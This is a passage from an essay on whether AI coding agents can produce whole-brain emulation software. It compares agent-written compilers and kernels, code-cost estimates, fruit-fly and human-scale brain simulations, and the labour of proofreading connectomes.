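or one in five billion. If a reliable test catches each failure and the agent tries again, with the same chance each time, the project needs about 125 attempts in all. Good tests therefore matter more to a large project than a modest improvement in the agent.

### Programs that teams of agents wrote

The best-documented large program written by AI agents is a compiler, which translates source code into instructions for a processor. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described it in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026). He had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write about 100,000 lines of code in the language Rust over two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three families of processor, but it relied on an existing compiler for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs,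 and the programs it produced ran slowly. Towards the end, new features and repairs frequently broke working features, and Carlini could not get the agents to fix several remaining limitations.

A month earlier Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had reported a much longer program of lower quality. Hundreds of agents wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week. The browser could display simple pages, but programmers who downloaded the code soon after the announcement could not compile it.

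In November an engineer at Anthropic asked Fable 5.2 for a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model directed more than 1,000 other agents, which wrote, tested and reviewed code for eight days. They produced a system that boots on a laptop, with drivers for the disk, keyboard and network, file storage, windows, a login screen and an installer, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). If 1,000 agents had run the whole time, they would have put in 192,000 hours, about what 100 people work in a year. CNews' *Нейросеть за одну неделю без помощи человека создала полноценную рабочую ОС. Видео* (2026) pointed out that outsiders could not judge the system's quality or security, because Anthropic did not publish the code when it announced the system. The published accounts did not give the code's length or cost.

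Smaller programs are easier to examine. The security researcher Matt Suiche, in *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes*, described a kernel compatible with part of Windows. It had about 5,100 lines in 27 files, started up, and passed all its own tests. One of the 12 initial tests had first failed because several threads shared a value that each should have kept separately, and Fable 5 found and fixed the fault. Suiche's *Fable 5's 38-Minute Kernel, Part II* reports that the model produced about 407,000 tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) and reread 27.5 million from storage. At Fable 5.2's prices, that would cost about $22.

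### Cheaper code

These programs are strong evidence that AI has made some kinds of code far cheaper to write. Boehm's formula, with the constants for the most demanding projects, gives 75 person-years for 100,000 lines. At $160,000 a person-year, that is $12 million, or 600 times what the agents' compiler cost. Productivity would take 55 years to rise 600-fold at Kurzweil's rate of one doubling every six years.

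The next table applies the same ratio to the program lengths worked out earlier for an emulation. It keeps Boehm's exponent of 1.2.

| Lines of code | Cost with human programmers | Cost at the compiler's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $190 million | $320,000 |
| 3 million | $720 million | $1.2 million |
| 10 million | $3 billion | $5 million |
| 5 billion | $5 trillion | $9 billion |

The last row is the program with separate rules for every pair of 10,000 kinds of neuron. At the compiler's rate, it would cost a little less than the aircraft industry's affordability limit of $10 billion. But the program is 50,000 times as long as the compiler, and nobody knows whether the formula holds for agents. The comparison also favors agents, because Boehm's figures cover finished products, including design and documentation, while Carlini stopped with faults unrepaired.

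Cost per line also varies a lot between AI projects. The compiler cost about 20 cents a line and Suiche's kernel less than half a cent. Different models wrote them, and the compiler had to pass much harder tests, so the gap isn't evidence of how cost grows with length.

Companies also report that AI saves time on real products. The payments company Stripe used Fable 5 to make one change throughout a 50-million-line program. Anthropic reported that this took a day and would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Google's agents are converting programs of more than 800,000 lines from C and C++ to Rust, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained*. Such work resembles the porting in Hanson's comparison, because the old program already determines what the new one must do.

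### A higher limit on size

Under Boehm's formula, only the budget limits a program's size, so a 600-fold fall in cost lets the same budget pay for a program about 200 times as long. The fall in cost would not raise a limit set by complexity itself.

Carlini's compiler seemed close to the limit of what its model could write. By the end, fixes were introducing new faults, as Lanier would have predicted, although human teams routinely write longer programs. But this was the limit of one model in February 2026, so it is weak evidence of a limit on software in general. Fable 5.2's operating system suggests that the limit has risen since, but nobody can tell by how much without the code.

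Stripe's 50 million lines of code are five times the highest estimate for an emulation in which each kind of neuron has its own rules. An agent can evidently work across a program of that size, at least when the program already runs and people have divided it into parts. Making one kind of change in thousands of places is easier than deciding how the parts should fit together.

A long program also has to stay correct while people and agents keep changing it. Pichai has cited a one-third drop in the number of times Google's developers had to undo a change, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. That is encouraging, but it is one company's figure, and it leaves out faults that nobody notices.

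In *Echoes of AI*, Borg and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled experiment on whether AI assistance makes code harder to maintain. Nearly all of the 151 participants were professional developers. Some added a feature to a small web application, with or without an AI assistant. Others then modified the resulting code without AI, and they were not significantly slower or worse at it when AI had helped with the original. But the application was small and the original developers had supervised the code as it was written, so the result may not hold for a million lines that nobody has read.

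It is feasible for people to read millions of lines of code, but less certain that they would understand how the parts interact. At an assumed 300 lines an hour, one person could review a million lines in about 3,300 hours, or less than two years of work, and a team could do it in a few months. Ten million lines would take one person about 17 years.

OpenAI said in September that each contributor was shipping several times as much code as before 2025, but The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work* reports the company's warning that the amount of code does not translate neatly into research progress.

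### Knowing what to write

Brooks's prediction that AI would bring only marginal gains was badly wrong for the compiler. But other people had already made most of the decisions about what the software should do. C has a published standard and large collections of test programs, browsers follow published rules, and Suiche's kernel imitated one that Microsoft had designed decades earlier.

Carlini also had the advantage of an established compiler, GCC. When his agents got stuck on the Linux kernel, he had GCC translate most of the files and the new compiler translate a random selection. If the resulting kernel failed, the new compiler must have mistranslated at least one of the files in that selection. The agents could track down each error by changing the selection.

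Brain emulation has no trusted reference to test new code against, as GCC provides for a new compiler. Experimenters can connect modelled neurons to living ones through electrodes, a technique called dynamic clamp, and see whether the circuit still behaves normally. This works for only a few cells at a time, usually in a dish or a simple animal. For most of the brain, an agent that wrote a wrong rule would get no signal that it was wrong, so the calculation for 100 unchecked steps applies.

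There is less evidence that AI can supply the missing knowledge. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with most of the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some who worked on the initial training had developed ideas with an agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ones. Staff still thought they were better than agents at choosing research directions and judging code quality, though one had no confidence that this would last.

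One result in biology is more hopeful. Mediasat reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but without Fable's safeguards, developed a method for predicting the structure of a virus's protein shell, and that the method accurately modelled 28 of the 34 shells it was tried on. Biologists can compare such predictions with structures they have measured. But an AI system working out the rules for an oxytocin neuron would need recordings from such neurons over hours as well as milliseconds, and faster programming does not produce those recordings.

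### Proof that a program meets its specification

Testing can only sample a program's behaviour, whereas a formal proof covers every case. A program called a proof checker can verify each step of the proof. A team of 1,000 Fable 5.2 agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that Lean, one such checker, can verify. This took them 30 hours, compared with 11 days for an earlier research version of Claude.

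Proof checkers can check proofs about software as well as mathematics. In 2009 Klein and colleagues proved that the code of a small operating system kernel, seL4, did exactly what its specification required. The kernel had about 8,700 lines and the proof took roughly 20 person-years, so few teams have attempted a similar proof. If AI agents greatly reduce that work, developers could prove that a simulation engine delivers every firing to every listed synapse after the right delay, however many processors it runs on. That would remove many of the faults that otherwise appear only when the whole brain is running.

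The proof would not show that the engine behaves like a brain. Let f be the rule by which a real neuron changes, R the equation that modellers have written for it, and F the rule that the finished program carries out. For any one step,

error between F and f ≤ error between F and R + error between R and f.

A proof can guarantee that the error between F and R is within the specified limit, but finding the error between R and f requires measuring a neuron.

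## The code of brain simulations that already run

Programs already simulate whole brains, ranging from a fruit fly's to models with as many neurons as a human brain. Their code can be used to test the estimate that an emulation's code grows with the number of kinds of parts in a brain and hardly at all with the number of neurons. The adult fruit fly gives the clearest evidence, because researchers have mapped its brain down to the synapses, the simulation code is public, and experimenters have tested the simulation's predictions on living flies.

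### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

Most of these programs treat each neuron as a leaky integrate-and-fire unit. Incoming signals push up the voltage across the cell's membrane, and the voltage leaks back towards its resting value. If it reaches a threshold first, the neuron fires and its voltage returns to rest. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used this version for the fly:

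dv/dt = (g − (v − v_rest)) / T,  dg/dt = −g / τ.

Here v is the neuron's voltage and g is its input from other neurons, both in millivolts (mV). T (20 milliseconds) sets how fast the voltage leaks, and τ (5 milliseconds) sets how fast the input fades. The resting voltage is −52 mV and the threshold is −45 mV, so the voltage has to rise by 7 mV for the neuron to fire. When another neuron fires, g jumps by the strength of the connection 1.8 milliseconds later. Inputs don't affect a neuron for 2.2 milliseconds after it fires.

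Suppose something holds g at 10 mV. The voltage then climbs towards −42 mV and crosses the threshold after

20 × ln(10/3) ≈ 24 milliseconds,

so the neuron fires about 38 times a second. If g stays at 6 mV, the voltage levels off at −46 mV and the neuron never fires.

Real inputs are brief. In the fly model, each synapse contributes 0.275 mV, so a signal through 20 synapses raises g by 5.5 mV. The voltage peaks about nine milliseconds later, but it rises by only 0.87 mV because most of the input has faded by then. A single signal would need about 160 synapses to make the receiving neuron fire, so usually several inputs have to arrive close together.

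### One rule for 127,400 neurons

Shiu and colleagues gave all 127,400 neurons in their model the same threshold, leak and delays. They set the strength of each connection by counting its synapses in the connectome, then made it positive or negative according to whether the sending neuron excites or inhibits others, which another program had predicted from the electron microscope images. The only constant they had to fit was the strength per synapse, 0.275 mV. They chose it so that stimulating the fly's sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second drove MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis (the fly's feeding tube), to about 80% of its maximum rate.

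The team wrote the model for Brian 2, a general simulator that accepts equations as text and generates the code to solve them. *Describing Brian 2 Models with SONATA* gives an example of the same form in which the equations take three lines. Stripped to its essentials, the whole fly model is about this long:

```
eqs = '''
dv/dt = (g - (v - v_rest)) / T : volt (unless refractory)
dg/dt = -g / tau               : volt (unless refractory)
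'''
cells = NeuronGroup(127400, eqs, method='exact', threshold='v > v_th',
                    reset='v = v_rest; g = 0*mV', refractory=2.2*ms)
cells.v = v_rest
links = Synapses(cells, cells, 'w : volt', on_pre='g += w', delay=1.8*ms)
links.connect(i=sender, j=receiver)
links.w = signed_synapse_count * 0.275*mV
run(1000*ms)
```

With code to define the constants, read the connection file, stimulate some neurons and record the results, the program would be about 20 lines long. The team's own model file is a few hundred lines long because it also silences chosen neurons, repeats trials and saves results. A full count would include Brian 2, which is far longer than either, but its developers wrote it for neuroscientists in general, and none of it is specific to flies.

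The team tested the model mainly on feeding. Earlier experiments had found ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can make a fly extend its proboscis. When the team stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, all ten types responded, and eight of the ten could make MN9 fire. MN9's response depended on the real wiring. When the team shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only one of 100 simulations.

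In a broader test, Shiu and colleagues used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies. The model had predicted that 11 types would lift the proboscis, and ten did. Four of the other 95 also did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. This overstates the model's skill, because only 14 types had any effect and predicting "no movement" every time would have scored 87%. Across all 164 predictions that the team could check, the model was right 91% of the time, or 84% with these 106 excluded.

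A few predictions are more impressive because they contradicted expectations. Researchers had linked one group of taste neurons, labelled Ir94e, with attraction to mild salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed feeding, though not when the taste of sugar was strong, and living flies behaved the same way. Another case came from the antennal grooming circuit, where two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to the same cell, through 103 and 78 synapses. The model predicted that only the group with 103 would excite the cell strongly, and recordings from flies confirmed this.

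Most of the failures the team could explain came from biology left out of the model. Every neuron in the model is silent until something stimulates it, so activating an inhibitory neuron by itself has no effect. This is probably why the model missed the role of a cell type called Phantom in feeding. It also missed Usnea, a cell type that seems to signal with neuropeptides, small molecules the model doesn't include. The results also depend on the assumption that glutamate inhibits neurons in the fly. When the team assumed the opposite, the false alarm rate among the 106 types rose from 1% to 16%.

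### Eon's simulated body

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that follows taste cues to food, stops to clean virtual dust off its antennae, and then eats. In the announcement carried by Human Progress, Eon claimed that the emulated brain's own circuits produced these behaviours, and that no earlier whole-brain emulation had closed the loop from perception to action. Eon also said the brain model was 95% accurate, which is probably the favourable figure from the 106 types.

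Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more modest account. Five people, including Shiu, had combined parts that others had already published. They used the 2024 model for the brain, a separate model for vision, and NeuroMechFly for the body. NeuroMechFly has 87 joints and runs in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Every 15 milliseconds of simulated time, the program passed sensory signals to the brain and motor signals back to the body.

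The new part was the link between brain and body, and much of it bypassed the brain model. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain towards the body. Eon used a handful of them as controls, including two for steering and one for forward speed. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, produced the leg movements. The team chose by hand how strongly a neuron's firing affected, for example, the speed of a turn. Vision, which the company called "decorative", barely affected what the simulated fly did.

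The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon Systems published the code for the brain, which came from the 2024 paper, but had not released the code that connected it to the body. Outsiders therefore could not inspect the connecting code or count its lines. Eon warned against treating the demonstration as proof that wiring alone is enough to recover a fly's behaviour. It suggested that recordings from living flies might show how the firing of descending neurons translates into movement, so that measured values could replace the hand-chosen ones.

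A blogger who was not a neuroscientist rebuilt part of the demonstration in about three days, with AI writing some of the code. *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?* describes the result, a five-second clip of a fly hop-shuffling forwards and turning slightly left. The fly moved because the program was forcing P9, a neuron that makes flies walk, to fire, though the blogger at first thought the fly was choosing to approach sugar. When the blogger tried to make the fly groom itself, the movement looked more like breakdancing. The programming was quick, but the blogger still lacked the correct mapping from neurons to limbs.

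### Flies playing video games

On 3 September 2026 Google and the Janelia Research Campus published a connectome of an adult male fly, with more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. It includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which the model in Eon's demonstration lacked. According to Gizmodo (2026), a software engineer was training a simulation of the connectome to play the game Doom by 6 September. A day later another developer posted a version that played Super Mario 64, in which Mario jumped and repeatedly bumped into walls. She said OpenAI's GPT Astra wrote all of her code. Someone else ran the full connectome inside Minecraft.

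In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault looked at the source code of as many demonstrations as he could find and reported that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of a fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber said it had learned one track too closely and could not play others, so it was making little use of what it saw. Other projects trained a flexible control program on top of the connectome, or adjusted its connection strengths until the output looked right. Such a control program might have learned the game with almost any network underneath. Mineault concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly, and that getting a full loop to work in an intact connectome was still a research problem.

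A hobbyist's web page, *A real fly brain · in your browser · no install*, simulates a fly's brain, nerve cord and body in a browser tab. According to the page, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning controls the fly's walking, and the connectome plays no part in it.

The September demonstrations are strong evidence that the simulation code is easy to produce. Amateurs had versions running within days of the data's release, so the timing depended on the mapping rather than the programming. The demonstrations are poor evidence about how hard it is to write code that faithfully emulates a fly, because a demonstration only has to look lifelike, and few of their makers compared the simulated neurons' activity with a real fly's.

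### General simulators

The programs that neuroscientists use every day contain much more code than the fly model, and they keep growing. NEURON, one of the most widely used, began in the mid-1980s as a tool for studying signals in the giant nerve fibres of squid. It now handles models ranging from the chemistry inside a cell to large networks of neurons.

*Modernizing the NEURON Simulator for Sustainability, Portability, and Performance* (Awile, Kumbhar and colleagues, 2022) gives several reasons why brain simulators become hard to maintain. Scientists use them in ways the original programmers didn't plan for, and old models have to keep working. Each new type of processor may need its own version of some of the code, and important parts of the code predate modern programming tools. The developers of Brian rewrote their simulator from scratch, and another group started a new one called Arbor,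 but Awile and colleagues point out that starting over makes it difficult to keep older models running.

NEURON also shows how a large simulator can keep biology out of its core code. Users describe new kinds of ion channels and synapses in a small language called NMODL, and a compiler turns the descriptions into fast code. The file for Hodgkin and Huxley's channels, which comes with NEURON, is about a hundred lines long, the lower of the two values assumed earlier for the rules of one kind of part.

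A general-purpose simulator uses more memory and runs more slowly than a specialized one. Kumbhar, Hines and colleagues explained in *CoreNEURON* (2019) that NEURON's designers wanted to let users define models flexibly and inspect them while they ran, and had not aimed for the best performance. Kumbhar's team therefore wrote a separate engine for very large models.

### The Blue Brain Project's 18 million lines

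The largest body of brain-simulation code comes from the Blue Brain Project, which ran in Switzerland from 2005 to the end of 2024. The project counts more than 18 million lines of code in its algorithms. That is well above ten million, the highest earlier estimate that did not require separate rules for every pair of cell types. The project's *Timeline and Achievements* lists more than 260 public repositories and a petabyte of data.

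The project's best-known simulation, published in 2015, modeled a small piece of rat cortex with about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. That is a quarter as many neurons as the fly model, though Blue Brain gave each neuron a detailed branching shape and many kinds of ion channel.

Running 31,000 neurons cannot have required most of the 18 million lines. The project's list of tasks includes working out the volume of each brain region, filling the regions with cells, growing the cells' branches by computer, and guessing which neurons connect. Blue Brain needed this software because it had no complete scan to copy. A team with a scan could replace much of the guesswork with measured shapes and connections, though it would need translation software to get them. The total also covers 20 years of separate studies, so any one simulation uses less code. Still, a project can accumulate this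 much code when its designers try to include the biology in detail and generate whatever they cannot measure.

### Supercomputer simulations

IBM's C2 simulator ran a mouse-scale model of 8 million neurons in the 2000s and later a cat-scale model of 1.6 billion. NEST, a general simulator for networks of simple neurons, simulated 1.86 billion neurons and 11.1 trillion synapses on Japan's K computer. That run took about 41 minutes to simulate one second, according to *Digital Twin Brain* (2023). *CORTEX* (2024) describes how another team modified a copy of NEST's code to simulate a cerebellum with 68 billion neurons.

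The 2025 mouse-cortex simulation on the Fugaku supercomputer had fewer neurons but modelled each in more detail. It had 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, and it tracked voltages and ion flows in many compartments of each cell, according to the Allen Institute. The team used the Allen Institute's modelling toolkit to turn biological data into a network, then ran it with a program called Neulite (University of Electro-Communications, 2025).

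Neulite is a deliberately small C program that specialises in one family of neuron models. The same code runs on machines from a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card, to the supercomputer Fugaku. The team kept the software that builds the network separate because it depends on many libraries, and could run it on an ordinary machine. Specialisation allowed the engine to stay small even though its neurons are far more detailed than those in the fly simulation.

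Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, one of the paper's 12 authors, told GeekWire that such a run does not make a model complete or accurate. He thought simulations of a monkey's brain were now technically within reach, but said making them realistic would take much more experimental data and model building.

Two recent simulations match the human brain in neuron count. In 2024 a Chinese team simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors. CerebroSim, the Shenzhen simulation with 100 trillion synapses, followed in 2026. Feng and colleagues built it with integrate-and-fire neurons, drew the connection strengths from a bell curve and kept them fixed, so the model cannot learn. As a biological check, they plotted the firing of 5,638 neurons from one area in a normal and an epileptic condition and described the differences. They acknowledge a mismatch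 between the output of such simulations and the signals that brain scanners record.

### Testing the prediction about code size

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Lines of code | People or years | What the team checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly, Shiu and colleagues, 2024 | 127,400 | 50 million | About 20 at minimum, plus Brian 2 | 27 authors, many of them experimenters or connectome builders | 164 predictions, 91% correct |
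| Fly with a body, Eon Systems, 2026 | About 140,000 | 50 million | Link to body unpublished | 5 people | Recognisable behaviour in a video |
| Rat cortex, Blue Brain Project, 2015 | 31,000 | 37 million | Over 18 million for the whole project | 20 years | Agreement with several earlier experiments |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | No count given | 12 authors | Technical feasibility, with the cortex at rest |
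| NEST on the K computer | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion | No count given | Developed since the 1990s | Speed and memory use |
| Human scale, Feng and colleagues, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | No count given | 7 authors | Speed, and firing patterns in 5,638 neurons |

The project with by far the most code in the table simulated the fewest neurons, so the table does not support the idea that more neurons need more code. Validation does not increase with size either, since the fly model has passed more biological tests than either of the human-scale simulations.

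Missing line counts prevent an exact comparison, but the number of authors sets a rough limit. CerebroSim has about 675,000 times as many neurons as the fly model. If code grew in proportion to neurons, even the 20-line version of the fly model would become

20 × 675,000 = 13.5 million lines,

or nearly two million lines for each of CerebroSim's seven authors.

A cleaner test is to run the same program on models of different sizes. Feng and colleagues started with a 128th of the full model on 144 computing nodes and increased both together until they reached the whole brain on 18,432 nodes. Computation time stayed between 2,867 and 2,930 seconds, and the model grew 128-fold without requiring more code. The models run on C2 and NEST also grew, by about 200-fold and 90-fold over a few years, but developers were reworking the code of both programs during that time. Those cases therefore show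 only that no new program was necessary.

### Where more code is needed

Adding neurons to a model requires new code only when the model outgrows the hardware it runs on. A small model fits on one processor. As it grows, programmers have to add code to split the work among several threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time, and later more code to split it among thousands of separate computers.

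CerebroSim's main innovations all deal with this problem. One is to bundle messages that are heading the same way. A message reporting that neurons have fired averages 357 bytes, whereas the network works best with packets of several thousand, so sending each message alone would waste over 95% of the network's capacity. The program can also send data while it computes other things, because a signal in the brain takes about 76 time steps on average to reach its target.

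Another innovation prevents two threads from adding an input to the same neuron at the same moment, which can cause one of the additions to be lost. The usual remedy, making each thread wait its turn, is slow. Feng and colleagues instead divided the neurons among the threads in advance, so that only one thread ever changes a given neuron.

This is difficult programming, but some of it only adds speed. The simulation also ran with standard communication functions, and the new ones made it between 59% and 262% faster. The team packaged the communication code and the random-number generator as libraries for other simulators, so the next team may not have to rewrite them.

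A body needs more code too, and how much depends on its senses and muscles. In Eon's demonstration, the physics simulator and movement controllers are much more elaborate than the equations for the neurons. A human emulation would need a different body, but a body simulator does not need more code because the brain has more cells. The hand-chosen links between neurons and movement might take only a few lines of code once someone has measured the right values.

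Richer biology is the most serious exception, because it adds new kinds of parts and interactions. NEURON's developers added a module for chemicals that react and spread inside and between cells. But more realism does not always require a longer program. The researchers who built the fly vision model that Eon used started with several visual tasks and complicated synapses. They told Machine Learning for Science (2024) that their breakthrough came when they reduced the model to simple synapses and a few essential tasks.

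As with the oxytocin neurons in Byrnes's example, neuropeptides would add little code to the fly model, perhaps a few dozen lines. That code would need a list of which neurons release each peptide and which respond to it, but the connectome does not include this information.

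## The work of turning a brain scan into a working model

The fruit fly model could be very short because others had already spent years producing the data it uses. Turning images of a brain into model data takes six steps, and the main obstacle differs from step to step.

| Step | What it involves | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Lining up neighbouring images | Code, and slices damaged in the laboratory |
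| Tracing | Following each cell from image to image | Code, which depends on hand-checked examples |
| Proofreading | Correcting the tracing errors | Labour |
| Finding synapses | Marking where cells signal to one another | Code for chemical synapses, measurement for electrical ones |
| Typing cells | Sorting neurons into kinds | Measurement |
| Estimating parameters | Giving each neuron and synapse its numbers | Measurement and theory |

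### From images to traced cells

An axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's output, passes through about 50,000 images per millimetre if the images are 20 nanometres apart. A tracing program can lose the axon wherever two images fail to line up. Zanichelli and colleagues report that alignment programs based on machine learning have cut genuine misalignments to as few as 0.06% of image pairs, which would still leave about 30 in a stack of 50,000. Better software cannot recover a slice destroyed during cutting. Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025), in *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing*, noted that nobody had yet traced neurons through a block of sliced tissue measuring even one millimetre in every dimension, and a mouse brain has about 500 times the volume of such a block.

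People once traced every cell by hand, which took about 11 hours per neuron in one early project. Neural networks now do the first pass. They make split errors, which break one neuron into pieces and remove real connections from the model data, and merge errors, which join two neurons into one and add false connections.

Programmers improve these networks mostly by training them on more corrected examples. In *Autoproof*, Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained a program on people's corrections to the map of a male fly's nervous system. It could deliver 90% of the benefit of one proofreading procedure at a fifth of the cost. In a second test, it attached 200,000 loose fragments to their neurons, which would have taken one proofreader four years. The share of connections captured rose by only 1.3 percentage points, because most of the remaining fragments were small.

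Networks also find chemical synapses, including 523 million in a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. Electrical synapses, or gap junctions, which pass current directly from one cell to the next, are harder to find. They often do not show up in electron microscope images, and a better detector cannot find the ones that are missing from the images.

### The cost of proofreading

Checking the traced cells is still the most time-consuming step, according to Januszewski and Rieger (2026) in *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping*. It took about 33 person-years for the first complete map of an adult fly's brain. UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain* reports that 287 researchers in more than 76 laboratories shared the work with volunteers from the public. Some years earlier, Schlegel, Costa and Jefferis had estimated that such a map would take between 500 and 5,000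 person-years of manual labour. They expected automated tracing to speed up the work, and it removed at least 93% of the labour they had estimated.

The full cost per neuron, from preparing the tissue to correcting the map, fell from an estimated $16,500 for the worm *C. elegans* to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. Zanichelli and colleagues give both figures in 2025 dollars. At those rates, the worm's 300 or so neurons cost about $5 million, and a larval zebrafish's 100,000 would cost about $10 million.

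Mouse neurons are larger and more complicated. Correcting just the nearby branches of one pyramidal neuron's axon takes about 40 hours, and people have fully proofread only about 2% of the neurons in the best-known cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. Asimov Press reports that Wellcome, a British research charity, estimated in 2023 that a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million to image and another $7–21 billion to proofread. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* puts the labour at about 100,000 person-years. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) adds about $800 million for alignment and automatic tracing. Proofreading would then account for 86–95% of the total cost.

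The price depends heavily on wages. Wellcome's figures imply $70,000 to $210,000 per person-year. Zanichelli and colleagues quote $10 an hour for outsourced proofreaders, and at that rate 100,000 person-years of 2,000 hours each would cost $2 billion. This helps explain why they cite a much lower estimate of more than $1 billion.

People have to proofread only because the tracing software makes mistakes. The labour this takes is therefore the best evidence in the whole process that software limits emulation. It does not suggest that complexity puts a ceiling on what the software can do, though, because the software has been improving quickly.

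### PATHFINDER and protein barcodes

PATHFINDER, an AI system from Google Research, generates many possible ways of joining fragments into whole neurons. A separate network then checks, over a wider area, whether each shape is plausible for a real neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues report that this made proofreading of high-quality images 84 times as fast as an earlier estimate.

Asimov Press gives the resulting speed as 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. If that means an hour of a proofreader's time, a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would take

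5 × 10¹¹ ÷ 67,200 ≈ 7.4 million hours,

or about 3,700 person-years. Another result gives nearly the same total. Januszewski and Rieger trained PATHFINDER partly on artificial neuron shapes, which human experts could not tell from real ones, and reduced its errors by 4.4%. They calculated that this would save 157 person-years on a mouse brain, so the whole job would take about 3,600.

This is about one twenty-seventh of Wellcome's 2023 estimate. If productivity doubled every six years, the rate Kurzweil gave for programmers, a 27-fold gain would take more than 28 years. But some of the gain came from better images, and nobody has yet proofread a whole mouse brain at this speed.

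At the wages implied by Wellcome's figures, 3,700 person-years would cost between $260 million and $780 million, which is closer to the cost of the imaging. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain, so at the same rate it would take nearly nine million person-years. The software would have to reduce the labor by another factor of a thousand to bring that down to 9,000.

Labelling neurons with protein barcodes makes them easier to trace. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, injects a mixture of viruses into a living mouse's brain. Each virus makes the cells it infects produce one of 18 marker proteins, and each neuron ends up with one of 2¹⁸ (262,144) possible combinations at random. Researchers then slice the brain, swell the tissue to five times its width in a gel, stain it for a few proteins at a time, and image it with a light microscope. If two nearby fragments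 carry the same combination, they probably belong to the same neuron, even when the tissue between them is missing.

In Payne and colleagues' pilot study, 80% of cells had a unique barcode, and the software could follow a labelled neuron eight times as far before making an error. Further stains let the software find about nine million synapses. The sample was a piece of hippocampus one fifty-thousandth the volume of a mouse brain. The method also depends on the viruses reaching nearly every neuron, but Zanichelli and colleagues cite a virus delivered through the bloodstream that reaches only 5–20% of brain cells.

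Barcoding replaces some software and labour with genetics and chemistry. Using it for a human emulation would mean infecting the person's brain with the viruses that carry the barcodes while the person was still alive.

### Cell types and their properties

The researchers who mapped the fly's brain sorted its neurons into more than 8,000 types, according to UKRI. That is close to the 10,000 used earlier as a high estimate for humans. But Shiu and colleagues used the same equations for every neuron in their model, so each type does not necessarily need its own code.

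Classifying a cell by its shape and wiring doesn't identify its ion channels and receptors, which electron microscopes mostly don't show. Payne expects this molecular information to be critical for realistic simulations. Researchers can get some of it from tissue that has been stained and expanded.

Researchers can sometimes use measured structure to estimate an electrical property they haven't measured. Holler and colleagues recorded from connected neurons in slices of mouse cortex, then imaged the same tissue with an electron microscope. They found that the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength. With a relationship like this, a short formula can set millions of parameters from a scan. Zanichelli and colleagues still consider the general problem of inferring function from structure unsolved, so finding formulas for most other properties depends on further neuroscience rather than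 programming.

### Forty years with the worm's wiring diagram

*C. elegans* is the longest-running test of how much a wiring diagram helps modellers emulate a brain. According to Scientific American, biologists had mapped the worm's 302 neurons and about 5,000 synapses by 1986, drawing the connections by hand. The work took 15 years and combined images from several worms. Forty years later, nobody has a validated emulation of the animal.

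*We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains*, an essay in Asterisk by a researcher who models the worm, describes past attempts. Two teams published plans for models in the late 1990s but built neither. In 2004 a group in Hiroshima released a simulated worm that recoiled when poked. They did not know the electrical properties of its neurons, so they used machine learning to find values that produced the right response. In 2011 David Dalrymple, who was working on the Nemaload project, wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020, but he dropped the project in 2012.

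OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has gone furthest in building general software for the job. According to its own roadmap, one command starts a simulation of all 302 of the worm's neurons coupled to a body made of about 100,000 particles, and the run it describes covers 15 milliseconds of movement. The neurons in that version drive the muscles but receive no sensory feedback from the body. The larger problem is that biologists had measured only a small subset of the worm's ion channels, so the team had to estimate the rest from related channels in other animals.

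Asterisk attributes the stall to this shortage of measurements. For decades, the only way to measure a neuron's electrical properties was patch clamping, attaching an electrode to the cell. An experimenter can do this with about three neurons at once. Without more measurements, nobody can tell from the worm whether the programming is hard.

Even between two worms of the same age and sex, as many as 40–50% of synaptic connections can differ. The worm also has more than 300 neuropeptides, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation that included them. In 2023, Randi and colleagues made the importance of neuropeptides clearer by stimulating individual neurons with light and measuring how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons, about a quarter of all possible pairs in the worm. The signals often took routes that the wiring diagram did not predict, because many travelled outside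 the synapses.

### The newest worm models

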